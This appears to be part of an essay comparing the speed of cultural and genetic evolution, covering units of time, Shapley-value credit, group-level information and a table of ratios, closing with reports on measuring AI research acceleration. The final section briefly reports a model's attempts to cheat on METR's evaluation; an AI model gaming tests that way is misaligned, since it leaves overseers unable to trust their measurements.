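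There is no agreed definition of a generation in culture. *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018) points out that an idea can go through many generations in one discussion. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) suggests that culture seems to be accelerating partly because we measure it in years, and people in cities with fast communications exchange ideas much more often than their ancestors did. For example, if they exchanged ideas 100 times as often and produced 20 times as many inventions a year, they would produce a fifth as many inventions per exchange.

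Time can also be measured as the process itself would experience it. Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings by the same factor, the inhabitants can't tell. At 1,000 times the original speed, they live through a century of work while 36.5 days pass outside. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, which would seem to have slowed down.

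He also retells an argument that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. On the researchers' own clock, every doubling still takes two years.

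The minds would notice the speed-up unless it applied to everything they deal with. If only the minds sped up, Hutter expects they would think more about each observation but have fewer observations to think about. For a plant breeder running at 1,000 times human speed, a nine-month wheat crop would feel like it took 750 years. Felt time might suit mathematics, but it is a poor measure of speed for any science that has to wait for crops or eclipses. Calendar time seems the right choice when processes compete with each other.

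### Who gets the credit

Science requires brains, which natural selection built. Some of what scientists achieve in a year is therefore due to selection, and the ratio of science's speed to selection's depends on how much.

Suppose people with human brains but no science could solve 10 problems, and people with both could solve 100. Science without human brains would solve none, as with the chimpanzees told to run experiments. Taking away science loses 90 solutions, and taking away human brains loses all 100. If we credit each with the solutions lost without it, the total is 190, although there are only 100 solutions.

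One way to make the shares add up is to credit each contributor with what it added when it arrived. Brains came first, so they get 10, and science gets the other 90. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, instead averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. If science had come first, it would have added nothing, and brains would then have added 100. Averaging the two orders gives brains 55 and science 45.

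Selection took about two million years to enlarge the human brain, and science has existed for roughly 400. Crediting them in historical order makes science 45,000 times as fast, while the Shapley value makes it about 4,100 times as fast. The choice of method changes the answer elevenfold, but not the ranking. Science would be slower only if it received less than one part in 5,000 of the credit. The amounts of credit used here are invented, but the durations are real, and the ranking depends mostly on their ratio.

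Culture also contributed to the brain's growth. Borg and colleagues describe how making and using tools favoured people with better working memory, attention and language, who could then invent and learn more. *Parallels and promising directions* points out that this effect is limited, because a social norm has to last an extremely long time to affect genetic evolution. The few that seem to have lasted long enough either helped bands of hunter-gatherers to survive or came with herding and farming.

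The problem is much smaller for comparisons within human history. If brains contributed about equally to farming and to industry, most of their contribution cancels out of the ratio of their speeds. It doesn't cancel when one of the speeds is that of natural selection, which produced the brains.

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested plotting optimized product against the optimization power put in, rather than against time. This removes time from the graph, but whoever draws it has to say how much of the input came from selection and how much from culture. He used the graph to argue that selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant force and had not needed exponentially longer for each advance. In 2013 he offered as evidence that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and called this "incredibly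 oversimplified". The comparison also assumes that the two steps were of similar size, which only an ordering could establish.

### When groups become the unit

Single cells once competed with one another, and later whole animals did. Biologists call such changes *major transitions*, and Peck and Waxman hope that reproductive information can help researchers study them. Because reproductive information can be calculated from traits instead of DNA, it could apply to a bee colony as well as to a bee. They think that groups may hold substantially more of it than individuals do, because groups can be very complex.

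The speed of culture can depend heavily on the unit chosen. Suppose 100 families in a village take turns using water from an irrigation channel. Any order of turns was equally likely at first, and after 50 years the village has settled on the one order that wastes the least water. The village holds log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, of information. A family that knows only its own place in the queue holds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Culture has therefore moved at 10.5 bits a year if the unit is the village, and at 0.13 bits a year if it is the family.

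Selection among groups also has fewer units to select from. Hledík and colleagues' limit of 600 bits per generation was for 10,000 people. If those people live in 100 villages, and only whole villages succeed or fail, we can treat each village as an organism with one parent. The same formula then gives a limit of 3 bits per generation, and a generation of villages might last for centuries. Extending the formula to villages is a stretch, but the result suggests that selection among groups would be extremely slow.

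But groups can change without such selection. Borg and colleagues note that a cultural variant can disappear while the person who carried it survives. The farmers can drop a bad schedule and try another the next day, so they can improve without any village failing.

Hutter's virtual society raises the same question. If extra computing power is used to add minds rather than speed them up, each mind is only as clever as before, but the society may produce more inventions per year. Whether progress has sped up then depends on whether we measure the society or the individual. Hutter doubts that the gain continues indefinitely, because it isn't clear that decisions get more intelligent as more people take part in them.

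### The ratios side by side

This table gathers the ratios of culture, or of individual learning, to genetic evolution.

| What is compared | Quantity | Clock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust in a simulation, with high genetic variation and no learning from parents | change beyond random drift | same run | about 1 |
| Songs, novels, cars and medical articles against wild animals (Lambert and colleagues) | standard deviations | generations | about 1 |
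| Artefacts against animals, over one year (Perreault) | logarithm of size | years | 1.5 |
| Artefacts against animals, over 1,000 years (Perreault) | logarithm of size | years | 5.7 |
| Cheese against lactase persistence | time to reach one standard | years | about 4.6 |
| Artefacts against living animals (Perreault) | logarithm of size | generations | 35 to 42 |
| Hunters' population against the largest animal brains (Hanson) | doublings | years | about 150 |
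| One to ten good books a year against useful DNA (after Hawking) | bits | years | 400,000 to 4 million |
| One person's memory against a population's genes | bits | one human generation | 170,000 to 840 million |
| Updates to a brain against rounds of selection (Pope) | steps | one human generation | 1.2 billion |

Some of the gaps come only from the choice of unit. Switching from years to generations explains most of the difference between Perreault's first ratio and his last, and Pope's ratio is the largest because it counts steps regardless of size. In the memory row, counting only what a child needs for language would reduce learning's lead by a factor of 70.

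Other gaps depend on facts about the world. Perreault's ratio rises from 1.5 to 5.7 with the unit and the clock unchanged, because changes in artefacts accumulate more. In the disgust simulation, culture's lead depends on how much genetic variation the population starts with and whether parents teach their children. The 5,000-fold spread in the row for memory comes largely from the dispute over whether genes act independently, a factual question that nobody has settled for whole genomes.

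The ratios jump from single figures to hundreds of thousands mostly because they measure different things. A potter can memorize many songs in a lifetime without making thicker pots, so a ratio of 5.7 for artefacts doesn't contradict one of 840 million for memory, and neither is the "real" speed of culture.

None of these ratios is clearly below 1, which supports ranking culture as faster than genes in humans. This isn't proof, because researchers chose what to compare, and the table omits adaptation to thin air, where genes were much faster.

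### Whether AI progress is accelerating

The 2008 dispute was about machines that improve themselves, and whether AI progress is now accelerating also depends on the scale used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an original trend in which this length doubled every four months, and a November update in which some abilities still grow exponentially. Steady doubling is an acceleration in hours but a constant speed on a logarithmic scale. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says, in the rest of its title, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found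 none of them useful. In June, METR (2026) warned that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. Progress looks slower on work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of task they can complete reliably there has grown far more slowly than METR's trend implies.

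The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's eleven-week study of the company, which found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on that version since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other methods of analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. A point on the index has no natural size, so "twice as fast" holds only on that scale, as with the chess programs. Anthropic's measures of how much AI speeds up its research differ even more. Staff using its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive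 as they would be without AI. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research, but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".
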